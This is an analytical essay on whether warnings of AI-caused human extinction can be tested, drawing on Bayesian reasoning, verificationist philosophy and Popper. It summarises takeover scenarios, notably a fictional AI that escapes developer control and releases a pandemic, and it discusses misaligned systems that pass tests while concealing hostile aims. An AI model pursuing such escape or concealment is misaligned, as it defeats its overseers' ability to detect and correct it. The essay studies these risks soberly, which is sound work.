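# Can predictions of existential catastrophe from advanced AI be assessed?

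## What exactly is predicted, and what could "assess" mean?

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Some researchers believe that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause one. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), names Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever among the signatories and describes them as the three most cited living scientists in the field. Other researchers and commentators consider the danger remote.

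The worry centres on superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, and on misalignment, which is when an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend. No superintelligence exists yet for anyone to examine, so part of the dispute is over what could count as evidence before somebody builds one.

### The warning and its opposite

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, give the starkest current version of the warning in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their thesis, which they mean literally, is that if any group, anywhere, builds a superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like today's understanding of AI, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die."

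Yudkowsky and Soares outline their reasoning in *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, a page of their book's online supplement. They argue that superintelligent machines would pursue ends that no human intended or asked for. Whatever those ends were, the machines could serve them better by taking resources that people need to stay alive. They would be able to do so because they could develop their own infrastructure and quickly make the world uninhabitable. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, explains why the machines' ends would differ from what people intended. Engineers build a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, not by writing it line by line, and nobody can predict its future behaviour by reading those numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares use the human craving for ice cream as an analogy. Evolution favoured organisms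 that survive and reproduce, but it produced creatures that want other things as well.

Part of this argument rests on the definition of superintelligence. In *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares assume that neither individuals nor groups of people could compete with a superintelligence in any practically important domain. They defend the assumption in the book's sixth chapter, but once it is part of the definition, human defeat in a conflict follows. Evidence is then needed that present methods can produce a system that meets the definition. On the looser definition above (far more capable at nearly all intellectual tasks), defeat is a separate factual claim, and Kraus disputes it. He points out that intelligence is not the same as power, and that a very clever system might still fail to steal a copy of itself from a well-guarded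 laboratory.

The opposite prediction is that if somebody builds a superintelligence by methods like today's, humanity will survive and keep control of its future. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity might survive. Scientific barriers might stop AI systems from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If extremely powerful systems are built anyway, their goals might keep them from destroying us, or people might reliably detect and disable the systems whose goals are dangerous.

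Of the ways humanity might survive, only harmless goals and reliable detection contradict Yudkowsky and Soares. Someone who expects a scientific dead end or a lasting ban can still accept their thesis in full, because it concerns what happens if advanced AI is built, and this person expects that nobody will build it. It is also possible to doubt that building it must lead to catastrophe without believing that it must be safe. Kraus, for example, considers the thesis unproven but adds that it is far too early for sceptics to declare victory.

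### Four claims that sound alike

Claims about AI ending humanity take several forms, and each calls for its own kind of evidence. "AI could end humanity" is a claim about possibility, while "AI will end humanity" is an unconditional forecast. "If anyone builds superintelligence by present methods, it will end humanity" is a conditional warning, which the book title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* abbreviates. "The probability that AI ends humanity is 10%" is a probability estimate. Speakers move from one form to another within a paragraph.

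One route to catastrophe is enough to establish the possibility claim, provided it breaks no known law and every step is achievable. Yudkowsky and Soares spend three chapters on such a route, the story of an AI system named Sable. In Kraus's summary, Sable secretly copies itself out of its developer's control, gains access to biological laboratories, starts a pandemic and improves itself into a superintelligence. Kraus finds several places where tighter security would have hindered Sable. His objections make this path less probable, which matters a good deal for a forecast, but they hardly weaken the claim that AI *could* cause a catastrophe.

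Refuting the possibility claim requires ruling out every route to catastrophe, and people usually attempt this by arguing that no AI system could ever become capable enough to cause one. Scott Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* quotes such an argument from the psychologist Steven Pinker, who says that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies that each generation of AI models has plainly been more intelligent than the one before, and that they will eventually surpass human intelligence. Pinker's limits do apply to every mind, but they rule out catastrophe only if they also keep every AI system below the dangerous level of capability, which needs separate support.

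The flat forecast is much harder to support. Its defender has to show that somebody will build the dangerous system, which depends on physics, money and politics, and that nothing will save us afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares do not make this forecast. They write that the situation "is not hopeless" because people can still prevent the creation of superintelligence. In an October 2026 interview, reported by IBTimes UK in *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity*, Soares said of extinction, "I don't think it's inevitable." A worldwide ban that held permanently would make the flat forecast false, but it would neither support nor contradict the conditional warning.

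Evidence for or against the conditional warning has to concern the link between building the AI and everyone dying, such as whether the aims that engineers train into a weaker system survive in a stronger one, or whether a misaligned system could get the means to overpower everybody. How much of this evidence we can gather in advance depends largely on whether there is a sharp break between AI systems weak enough to study safely and the first ones strong enough to kill us. Yudkowsky and Soares think the two kinds operate under different conditions, so good results with the weaker kind carry over badly. On their view, the most important evidence won't be available until it is needed. Kraus replies that they never make clear why the break should be so clean. Without a clean break, every new generation of systems would be a partial test of the next.

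Small differences in wording also affect what the prediction claims. One reviewer, in *Book Review If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, agrees with the thesis if "probably" is added before "dies". A single case of humanity surviving alongside a superintelligence would then no longer refute it. "Anything remotely like current techniques" is also vague, and someone would have to specify how different a new method must be before the warning stops applying.

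### What a number leaves out

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Published figures range from near 0 to near 1, partly because people are answering different questions.

Predictions differ first in which outcomes they count as catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They leave out a world in which AI systems hold political control but allow humans a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares, puts the odds at 2.6% that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone, and separately at about 8% that people use AI to bring about extinction or permanent disempowerment in some other way. The resulting P(doom) is below 3% or near 10%, depending on whether deliberate misuse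 counts.

The predictions also differ in their dates and conditions. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that Soares thinks it more likely than not that humanity does not have ten years left. MIRI puts extinction at "upward of 90%" without an aggressive policy response in the near term. These figures do not conflict, because only MIRI's is conditional on governments failing to act. Both differ from the conditional warning, which includes no date or assumption about governments.

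A little arithmetic shows how much a bare number can hide. Leave aside catastrophes that need no superintelligence, such as a war between humanity and millions of AI systems of merely human ability. Then:

P(catastrophe) = P(someone builds superintelligence) × P(catastrophe, if someone builds it)

Suppose Anna sees a 95% chance that superintelligence would kill us if anyone built it, but only a 10.5% chance that anyone will manage to build it. Ben is sure that somebody will build it and sees a 10% chance that it ends badly. Both report a P(doom) of 10%, but Anna agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares's conditional warning, while Ben thinks it is badly wrong. An experiment on whether training gives AI systems the intended aims could therefore change Ben's P(doom) a lot and Anna's very little.

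Even when its terms are defined, a probability needs support, such as a record of similar cases or a forecaster's past results. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives the hypothetical example of announcing an 80% probability that aliens will land on Earth within ten years. Nobody would take that figure seriously without asking for the evidence, and the paper argues that readers should treat figures about AI the same way.

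### Five things "assess" can mean

A claim is *meaningful* if we can tell what would make it true and what would make it false. It is *verifiable* if some observation could establish that it is true, and *falsifiable* if some observation could contradict it.

The claim "the 8:15 bus is never late" is falsifiable, because one bus arriving at 8:25 would contradict it. That does not mean the claim is false. It can't be verified in the same way, because however many mornings the bus has been on time, it could still be late tomorrow. "The bus comes when it comes" is not falsifiable, since no arrival time could count against it, and for the same reason it doesn't help anyone plan a journey.

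A claim is *testable in practice* if we can check it before the decision is due, using means we have and are willing to use. A passenger could check the claim that a bus runs on time by watching the stop for a month. If she must decide tonight how to get to a job interview tomorrow, the claim is still falsifiable, but she can't test it in practice. A claim is *supportable by degrees* if some observation within reach would make it more or less probable. If the passenger knows that the bus was on time on each of the last twenty mornings, she has a good reason to rely on it tomorrow, though not proof that it will be on time.

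The same distinction applies to the conditional warning. If somebody built a superintelligence by present methods and people were still flourishing centuries later, that would contradict the warning about as clearly as any observation could. But this test is useless before the decision to build, because running it means doing the thing whose safety is in dispute. Critics who call the warning unfalsifiable may therefore mean that no possible observation could contradict it, or only that no such observation will arrive in time. The second complaint is much easier to defend, and it leaves open whether evidence could support or weaken the warning by degrees.

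### How evidence moves a probability

Bayes' rule gives support by degrees an exact form. It is simplest in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The *prior* is the probability of a claim before the evidence is considered. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times as probable the observation is if the claim is true as it is if the rival claim is true. If the prior is 10% and the likelihood ratio is 3, multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9 by 3 gives odds of 3 to 9, or 1 to 3, which is a probability of 25%.

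Counting cases gives the same answer. Suppose the claim is true in 100 of 1,000 cases, and the observation occurs in 60% of those and 20% of the other 900. The observation then occurs in 60 cases where the claim is true and 180 where it is false, so the claim is true in a quarter of the 240 cases with the observation.

A likelihood ratio of 1 means that the observation was equally probable under both hypotheses, so it leaves the prior unchanged, however striking it is. This matters for tests of AI systems. MIRI argues that an AI system can give the answers its developers want on an ethics test without having human values, and its *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* adds that a superintelligent adversary would not reveal its intentions. Anyone who thinks that a misaligned system would pass a given test as reliably as a well-behaved one has to assign a pass a ratio of 1, so a pass gives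 them no reason to worry less.

Failing a test can change the probability of misalignment much more than passing it. In an invented example, well-behaved systems pass 99% of the time, misaligned ones pass 90% of the time, and the prior probability of misalignment is 10%. A pass is slightly less likely from a misaligned system than from a well-behaved one (a ratio of 90 to 99), so it lowers the probability of misalignment to about 9%. A failure is ten times as likely from a misaligned system, so it raises the probability to about 53%.

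The likelihood ratio also depends on which rival view the warning is compared with. A failed test counts against an optimist who expected AI systems to behave well from the start, but only slightly against one who expected early failures that engineers would correct. Doctors can work out likelihood ratios by counting patients with and without a disease. There are no superintelligences to count, so people have to derive the ratio for the conditional warning from their theories of how such systems would behave. Those theories must be definite enough to yield a ratio.

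People who agree on the ratio can still disagree on the answer. After an observation with a ratio of 3, someone who starts at 1% ends at about 3%, and someone who starts at 50% ends at 75%.

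## Is a warning meaningful if nobody would be left to confirm it?

Nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio for a claim that has no definite meaning. In the 1920s and 1930s the logical positivists, a group of philosophers centred on Vienna, argued that a statement of fact has no meaning unless some experience could count for or against it. A prediction of human extinction may not meet this standard, because nobody would be alive to see it come true. This problem does not apply to every existential catastrophe. If humanity survived but lost control of its future, people could report the loss, though they could never be sure it was permanent.

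### The verification principle

The best-known English version of the idea comes from Ayer (1952), in *Language, Truth, and Logic*, first published in 1936 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Alfred Jules Ayer*). Ayer holds that a sentence states a fact, for a given person, only if that person knows what observations would lead them to accept it as true or reject it as false.

For Ayer, a statement could be meaningful even if nobody was able to make the observations that would verify it. When he wrote, no rocket could take him to the far side of the moon, but he knew what he would look for if he got there. "There are mountains on the farther side of the moon" was therefore verifiable in principle, though not in practice. He contrasted it with a line from the metaphysician F. H. Bradley, that the Absolute "enters into, but is itself incapable of, evolution and progress." Ayer could not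 conceive of any observation that would show whether this was true.

Ayer also called a proposition verifiable in the strong sense if experience could establish it conclusively, and in the weak sense if experience could make it probable. Some positivists had made the strong sense their test of meaning, but Ayer thought this excluded too much. "All men are mortal" would fail, since no finite number of deaths shows that the next person will die. Some of his colleagues accepted this and called such laws an important kind of nonsense, which Ayer dismissed as a hedge. He held that every factual statement is at most a probable hypothesis, so under the strong test no one could state any facts.

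"All men are mortal" has the same apparent problem as a prediction of human extinction, because no human could record the death of the last human. Few people would call the sentence meaningless for that reason.

A University of Notre Dame course handout (2011) defines the strong test this way: a statement is conclusively verifiable if some set of observation statements entails it. The conditional warning does poorly on this definition if the observers must be human, because any human who reported that all humans were dead would be wrong. It can still meet Ayer's weak standard, because the last few thousand people alive, with the machines still advancing on them, would have excellent reason to think it true.

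### The stars after the last mind

The Harvard philosopher C. I. Lewis discussed a similar problem in *Experience and Meaning* (1934). He considers the hypothesis that if "all minds should disappear from the universe," then "the stars would still go on in their courses." Lewis calls this "humanly unverifiable," but he thinks that only keeps us from being certain the hypothesis is true and doesn't affect what it means.

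Lewis's reason is that "verifiable" has two meanings. It can mean that we would recognise certain experiences as confirming a claim if we could have them. It can also mean that we can get to those experiences, step by step, from our present position. Knowledge may require the second, because knowing involves some assurance of truth, but meaning requires only the first. Lewis says imagination is enough for meaning. We can picture the stars in a universe without minds by imagining how they would look to a mind like ours if one were there. He adds that people can think meaningfully of a future in which humanity has "run its cosmic course" and all consciousness has gone.

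Moritz Schlick, who led the Vienna Circle, gave the positivists' answer in *Meaning and verification* (1936). He agreed with Lewis that the sentence about the stars is meaningful, but argued that it is also verifiable in the sense that matters to a positivist. A claim needs only the *logical* possibility of verification, meaning that somebody could describe the verifying circumstances without breaking the rules of the language. "Rivers flow uphill" meets this requirement even though it is false, while "The campanile is 100 feet and 150 feet high" fails because it describes nothing. Schlick called our inability to check on the stars once everyone has gone "merely empirical."

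He went further and argued that experience already gives us every reason to believe the hypothesis, because astronomers state the laws of celestial motion without mentioning human bodies. Human deaths alter the course of the stars no more than a volcanic eruption or a change of government in China does.

Schlick and Lewis disagreed about how a claim about a universe without minds could be verified. Schlick held that raw experience belongs to nobody, so verification without a mind is logically possible, while Lewis thought that all experience is somebody's. Lewis saw the same difficulty with another person's pain, since any check I made would give me only my own experience. He concluded that a claim may sometimes be meaningful even if it cannot be verified.

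A prediction of human extinction is meaningful on both Lewis's view and Schlick's. It concerns humans, so other observers, such as a visitor from another planet or the AI system itself with its cameras running, could confirm it without contradiction. Schlick's confidence about the stars doesn't carry over to this prediction, because it rested on centuries of observing them. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, and the warning is that its arrival would make a difference to us.

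Both men also discussed life after death, which in one respect is a closer comparison than the stars. Schlick's method for verifying it was "Wait until you die!" A woman who expects to survive death can find out that she was right, but not that she was wrong. "Humanity will survive superintelligence" has the same structure for humanity as a whole, so it is as hard for us to see that prediction refuted as it is to see the warning confirmed.

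### Four possible outcomes

Either somebody builds a superintelligence by methods like today's or nobody does, and either everyone dies or humanity survives. That gives four combinations.

| What happens | The warning is | Who could observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody builds it and everyone dies | borne out, if the AI caused the deaths | no human afterwards; perhaps the AI |
| Somebody builds it and humanity survives | refuted | the survivors |
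| Nobody builds it and everyone dies | untouched | no human afterwards |
| Nobody builds it and humanity survives | untouched | everyone |

The first outcome has to include the right cause. If an asteroid killed everyone a week after engineers switched the system on, the prediction "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" would be true by accident, and the reasoning behind it might still be wrong.

If humanity survives the construction of a superintelligence, the warning is false, but because it sets no deadline, it is hard to say when it has been refuted. A month after the launch, defenders of the warning could reasonably say that the machine was still gathering resources, but that reply would be hard to take seriously after two hundred peaceful years. People who want survival to count as a refutation should therefore agree on a period beforehand.

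In the third row, everyone dies of something else, such as a nuclear war or an attack by AI systems with no more than human ability. Such an attack would prove some people with a high P(doom) right, but it would not confirm Yudkowsky and Soares's claim about superintelligence.

The world is currently in the last row of the table. Critics sometimes point out that people have worried about AI for years and we are all still here. This is a good argument against anyone whose predicted date has passed, but not against the conditional warning. Only one of the four outcomes would let people see the question settled, and in that outcome the warning is wrong. Survivors' records could therefore contain refutations of the warning but never a confirmation.

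### Agreeing on what somebody built

Human survival would refute the warning only if both sides agreed that someone had built the kind of system it describes. Suppose a company announces a superintelligence, and ten years later it has killed nobody. Critics say the warning has been refuted. Its defenders answer that the system was never superintelligent, or that the company's methods were nothing like those of the 2020s. They could be right, since a company can call any product superintelligent. But if they decide what counts as superintelligence only after seeing whether people survived, no outcome could refute the warning.

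Scientists protect their theories in similar ways, and often reasonably. In the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. Adams and Leverrier calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to cause the deviation, and Galle found Neptune there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, the philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that if Galle had found nothing, astronomers would have kept Newton's theory and blamed the atmosphere, or asteroids that hid the planet. Such excuses do no harm when somebody can check them independently, for instance by looking for the asteroids. People could do the same kind of check on "It wasn't really superintelligent" if they agreed beforehand how to tell whether a system is superintelligent.

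Yudkowsky and Soares include human defeat in their definition of superintelligence. An AI system that attacked humanity and lost would therefore not count as a superintelligence, and its defeat would not refute their warning. A fair test has to identify a superintelligence by something other than whether it kills us. The two sides could agree on a list of research, engineering and strategic tasks at which the system must beat the best human teams, and on which training methods count as "remotely like current techniques." No list would be perfect, and a defender of the warning might object that a system could pass every item and still lack the abilities that make a superintelligence dangerous. Defenders should raise that objection before anyone switches the system on.

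### When people heed the warning

If governments ban superintelligence and the ban holds, the warning's condition, that someone builds it, is never met. The warning will have succeeded as advice, but events will never test it as a prediction. A century later, one historian could write that the ban saved humanity and another that it deprived humanity of a hundred years of medical progress, and nothing that had happened would contradict either.

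If nobody builds a superintelligence, how we should judge the warning depends on what "if" means. In elementary logic, "if A, then B" is a *material conditional*, which is false only when A is true and B is false. On this reading, "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" would automatically be true, and so would "if anyone builds it, everyone lives."

Reading the warning as a material conditional fits the dispute badly. Suppose Clara sees a 1% chance that anyone will build a superintelligence and a 10% chance that it kills everyone if they do. The material conditional is false only if somebody builds it and humanity survives, which she gives a probability of 1% × 90%, or 0.9%. She must therefore consider the conditional 99.1% likely to be true, even though she disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares and thinks humanity would very probably survive a superintelligence.

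The two historians disagree about a *counterfactual*: if somebody had built a superintelligence, everyone would have died. The fact that nobody built one does not make this true. People usually judge counterfactuals from similar cases. A waiter who catches a falling wine glass can be confident that it would have broken, because other glasses have broken on the same floor. The historians would have no earlier superintelligences to compare, so they would have to argue from a theory or from weaker AI systems.

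A third reading treats the warning like a *bet that is called off* if its condition fails. If two friends bet on a tennis match and rain cancels it, each keeps their money, and the cancellation doesn't show which of them judged the players better. Likewise, the warning is void as long as nobody builds a superintelligence. The relevant probability is that of death *given* that somebody builds one. Clara puts it at 10%, and this is the number that she and Yudkowsky disagree about. The called-off bet therefore fits the warning best as a forecast made in advance, while the counterfactual reading fits the argument that people would have afterwards.

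### The Year 2000 problem

The Year 2000 computer problem led to an argument of this kind. Programmers had for decades stored years as two digits to save memory, so software might read 2000 as 1900. In the late 1990s, many experts warned of failures in banking, power supply and transport. Companies and governments spent, by common estimates, hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and 1 January 2000 brought only scattered and mostly minor faults. Some people concluded that the experts had exaggerated the danger. Many of the programmers replied that their repairs had prevented serious failures.

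The experts' warning came in two forms. The first, "Essential systems will fail on 1 January", was an unconditional forecast that frightened people into making repairs, which helped to make it false. The second, "If nobody repairs the software, essential systems will fail", did not become false, but its condition was not met, at least wherever programmers made the repairs.

Predictions can also be self-fulfilling. Jordan (1963), in *Philosophy and Ideology*, describes a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false picture of a situation that leads people to behave in ways that make it true. If depositors believe a rumour that a sound bank is failing and all withdraw their money at once, the bank may fail. In both cases the prediction helps cause the outcome, so the outcome is a poor guide to how good the prediction was.

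People could still learn much about what would have happened without the repairs. Engineers set the clock forward on copies of their systems and watched what broke. Some organisations and countries had also done much less than others. Sceptics pointed out that most of these avoided disaster, and defenders of the repairs replied that these organisations and countries relied less on old software or had benefited from repairs made elsewhere. Both sides had evidence, though the dispute was never fully settled.

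A worldwide ban on superintelligence would leave much less evidence for judging the warning. There would be no country that had built superintelligence to compare with the others, and if one did build it, the warning is that everyone would die in the other countries too. The danger also has no fixed date. Studying weaker AI systems is the closest engineers can get to testing a superintelligence in advance, but whether those systems resemble one closely enough is disputed.

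### Prediction and prophecy

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Karl Popper distinguished conditional scientific predictions ("If X takes place, then Y will take place") from unconditional prophecies ("Y will take place"). He thought that natural science consists mostly of conditional predictions. Astronomers do prophesy eclipses, but by combining conditional laws with the information that the conditions hold. Over long periods this works only for systems that are "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent," which is nearly true of the solar system but not of modern society.

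Popper was criticizing historicism, the belief that history follows laws that let us predict its course. He also objected that historicists rely on trends, which can reverse when the conditions behind them change, and that they overlook the growth of knowledge. That growth shapes history, but no society can predict it scientifically, because predicting a discovery would mean already having made it. The encyclopedia cites Hudelson, who counters that Popper never showed that laws of social development are impossible.

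"AI will end humanity" is a prophecy in Popper's sense, and so is Soares's estimate that we more likely than not have less than ten years left. Both depend on budgets, elections and inventions that nobody can predict from scientific laws. MIRI's figure of more than 90% is conditional on governments failing to act, but it still rests on the assumption that somebody will succeed in building an AI capable of ending humanity.

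The warning in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a conditional prediction. It partly avoids Popper's point about knowledge, because Yudkowsky and Soares limit it to an understanding of AI like today's. If researchers learned how to give a superintelligence the aims they intended, the warning would no longer apply.

The conditional form alone does not count for much, though, since "If a comet appears, the king will die" is conditional too. Popper's model was a prediction that follows from scientific laws, such as the prediction that a metal rod will expand if heated. No tested law leads from superintelligence to extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a series of claims about what AI systems will want, what they will be able to do and how people will respond. The claims about how people will respond concern a society that is neither isolated nor repeating itself, so some of Popper's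 objections to prophecy still apply to the "then" half of the warning. The claims about what AI systems will want are the most likely to rest on something like a law, because engineers train new systems all the time and can observe whether those systems have the intended aims.

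## Must a theory of catastrophe predict anything that can be checked beforehand?

Checking whether new AI systems have the intended aims helps assess the warning only if the theory behind it predicts something about what engineers will find. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory makes no clear predictions of this kind.

### What the critics ask for

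Barnett and colleagues agree that it would be unreasonable to demand an existing hostile superintelligence as proof. But they want a theory that has evidence behind it and makes testable predictions about earlier, weaker systems. They write that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligences, meaning that nobody can test its warning in practice.

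They also object to how Yudkowsky and Soares have treated new evidence. By their account, the two men did not foresee today's language models (AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text, such as those behind ChatGPT) or predict that systems this capable would be easy to make friendly. When such systems appeared, Yudkowsky and Soares replied that their theory had always been compatible with them.

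Barnett had complained about this before, in response to a MIRI announcement about its communication strategy. He wrote that MIRI's researchers rarely make new predictions about what will happen before the catastrophe, and that anyone whose model supports sweeping, confident claims should be able to draw such predictions from it. He still considered the danger more than negligible, putting the chance of catastrophe this century at somewhere under 20% without a global pause.

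Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, raised the same issue in *Why AI Will Save the World* in June 2023. He asked, "What is the testable hypothesis?" and "What would falsify the hypothesis?" He also asked how people would know that they were entering a danger zone. He reported that the main reply was that he couldn't prove catastrophe wouldn't happen. The question about the danger zone is the most useful of the three for decision-makers, because an answer would give them warning signs to look for.

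These critics have money at stake. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu run Mechanize, an AI company, and Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies. Their financial interest is a good reason to check their factual claims, but anyone can judge whether a theory makes predictions by reading it.

The charge goes slightly too far. In a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, Yudkowsky and Soares write that there will be no simple, predictable relationship between what programmers think they are commanding and what an AI actually gets trained to do. Engineers already train AI systems, so this claim applies to present systems too. If engineers learned to forecast which preferences each training run would produce, and were repeatedly right, that would count against the claim. But the claim doesn't specify how often mismatches should occur, so it is hard to say how many correct forecasts would refute it.

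Yudkowsky and Soares also cite evidence from present systems. Their supplement lists six kinds of misbehaviour, such as cheating on coding tasks, as what their theory predicts, though Barnett and colleagues think the same behaviours look distinctly human. Whoever is right, anyone who counts such cases in the theory's favour takes on a commitment, because the probabilities have to balance:

P(theory) = P(seen) × P(theory, if seen) + P(not seen) × P(theory, if not seen)

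Suppose Dora gives the theory a probability of 50%. She thinks there is a 40% chance that present systems will misbehave in this way, and would raise her probability to 65% if they did. She must then lower it to 40% if they don't, because the two possible results, weighted by their chances, must average to her current 50% (40% × 65% + 60% × 40% = 50%). It is therefore inconsistent to count these cases as support for the theory while denying that their absence would have been evidence against it.

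Some defenders accept part of the criticism. In the discussion of *The unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence*, one concedes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* would have been more impressive if it had made bold near-term predictions that came true.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Yudkowsky answers the demand for earlier predictions by saying that end points can be easier to predict than the steps on the way. The usual illustration is Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any human. An amateur playing against it can't predict its moves but can be almost certain that it will win.

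We can sometimes predict an outcome without knowing when it will happen. If a radioactive atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can say in which second it will decay, but the chance that it hasn't decayed after an hour is 1 in 2^60, or roughly one in a billion billion.

People are confident in both cases because there is a long record of past contests. Chess ratings are calculated from game results, and each additional 400 points of difference multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess*, titotal gives an amateur's estimated chance of beating Stockfish as 1 in 1.3 million, which corresponds to a rating gap of about 2,450 points. There is no such record of contests between humanity and superintelligences.

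Theories that predict an end point also tend to predict something on the way to it. Physicists can't say when a single radioactive atom will decay, but they can say when half of a large sample will have decayed. A climate forecast for 2100 implies something about 2040 and 2070, though not about next month's weather. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear in the sky next week. Barnett's request for some earlier predictions is therefore reasonable, but it would be unreasonable to expect the theory to predict every stage of AI development.

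titotal also tested how far Stockfish's advantage carries over to an unequal game. When the program started without its queen, titotal won easily by exchanging pieces at every opportunity. When it started without two bishops, titotal lost the first game and won the second. One reader had put titotal's chances at 1% without the queen and 0.2% without the bishops. That reader had expected titotal to play an ordinary amateur's game, and pointed out afterwards that Stockfish had never been trained on such starting positions. The program's record was thus a poor guide to a contest that differed only in how the pieces stood at the start. This doesn't show that humans would beat a superintelligence, however, because titotal won by adapting to a new situation, and a superintelligence should be better at that than any human.

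Barnett doubts that the chess comparison fits. Chess has two players, and one can win only if the other loses. He asks why all humans should count as one player and all AI systems as the other, whether the AI would want to win, and whether winning means killing everyone or merely having more resources. A comment on *When do brains beat brawn in chess* adds that superior intelligence may matter less where events are chaotic. For example, even a much cleverer person would struggle to predict the weather a year ahead better than anyone else. However, *Generalisation isn't actually that important* points out that Stockfish misjudges some positions and still crushes human players, so an AI system wouldn't have to be good at everything to defeat us.

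The chess argument shows at most that a vastly superior opponent would win a contest, which Yudkowsky and Soares already include in their definition of superintelligence. It can't settle the harder question of whether there would be a contest, because Stockfish's programmers gave it the aim of winning.

### Before and after

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that the most important tests can't be done early. In the period they call "before", an AI system is too weak to kill everyone or to resist attempts to change its goals. In the period they call "after", it could kill everyone if it tried, so it must never try. Engineers can test their ideas only in the first period, but the ideas have to work in the second, on the first attempt.

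*A Closer Look at Before And After*, an online supplement page that a reader copied into the discussion of *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI system that sees no realistic chance of killing everyone is in a different situation from one that does. It compares this to testing whether your co-worker Bob should be dictator of your country by first making him mock dictator of your town. Bob behaves well, but he knows that the townspeople can still beat him up, so his good behaviour is little evidence of what he would do with an army.

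Researchers could try to fake such a chance in the laboratory. They would then need a theory of how the AI thinks to judge whether its state of mind in the laboratory matched what it would be if the chance were real. Yudkowsky and Soares object that this theory would itself be untested. An AI's mind may also change a good deal as it becomes a superintelligence.

The page comes close to directly answering the charge of unfalsifiability when it responds to the complaint that Yudkowsky and Soares want something unscientific. They suggest talking to the designers of space probes, who can't fully test a probe in the conditions it will meet. These engineers sometimes succeed on the first attempt because they have robust tools and strong predictive theories. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI researchers have neither, so they should not push ahead.

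This is a good argument against relying on the friendly behaviour of weak systems, but a less complete answer to Barnett and colleagues. The theories used to guide a space probe are trusted because they made many successful predictions on Earth and in earlier missions. Yudkowsky and Soares don't have a comparable theory of how minds change as they become more powerful, and they need one to justify being nearly certain that the result will be lethal. They would need much less to support the weaker claim that nobody knows how to make the result safe.

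### The colleague's cookies

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its real aims, because its developers trained it until it acted friendly. They say that many goals could lead an AI system to play a friendly role, and that most would turn out badly if pursued hard. Barnett and colleagues reply that the same could be said of anyone. Someone who brings homemade cookies to the office might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone, and perhaps most of the possible motives aren't generous. They argue that poisoning is still implausible without specific evidence of a plot.

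We eat the cookies a colleague brings to work because the prior probability of poison is very low. Suppose that one colleague in ten million is a poisoner, and that a poisoner is certain to bring cookies today, while a harmless colleague brings them one day in fifty. The likelihood ratio is then 50 in favour of poison, but the probability of poison rises only from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 200,000. The prior is low because people have shared food at work for generations with very few murders.

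We have no such history with powerful AI systems, so we can't simply carry the low prior over to them.

Barnett and colleagues have another argument, which depends less on the prior. Millions of people use AI systems every day, often in situations that never appeared in the training data, and as of November 2025 they had rarely if ever caught one plotting to kill everyone. Suppose that a harmless system never shows signs of such a plot, while a hostile one shows them in one conversation out of 10,000, independently each time. The chance that the hostile system shows none in 100,000 conversations is 0.9999^100,000, or about 1 in 22,000. The table gives the probability that a system has hostile aims after 100,000 conversations without such signs.

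| Probability beforehand | If a hostile system slips once in 10,000 conversations | If a hostile system never slips |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 1 in 2.2 million | 1% |
| 50% | about 1 in 22,000 | 50% |
| 90% | about 1 in 2,400 | 90% |

If a hostile chatbot would occasionally slip, then after enough friendly conversations even someone who began 90% sure that the system was hostile should end up almost sure that it has no hostile aims. If a hostile chatbot would never slip, friendly conversations are no evidence either way. Unlike the conclusion about cookies, which depends on the prior, the conclusion about chatbots depends mainly on whether a hostile one would slip.

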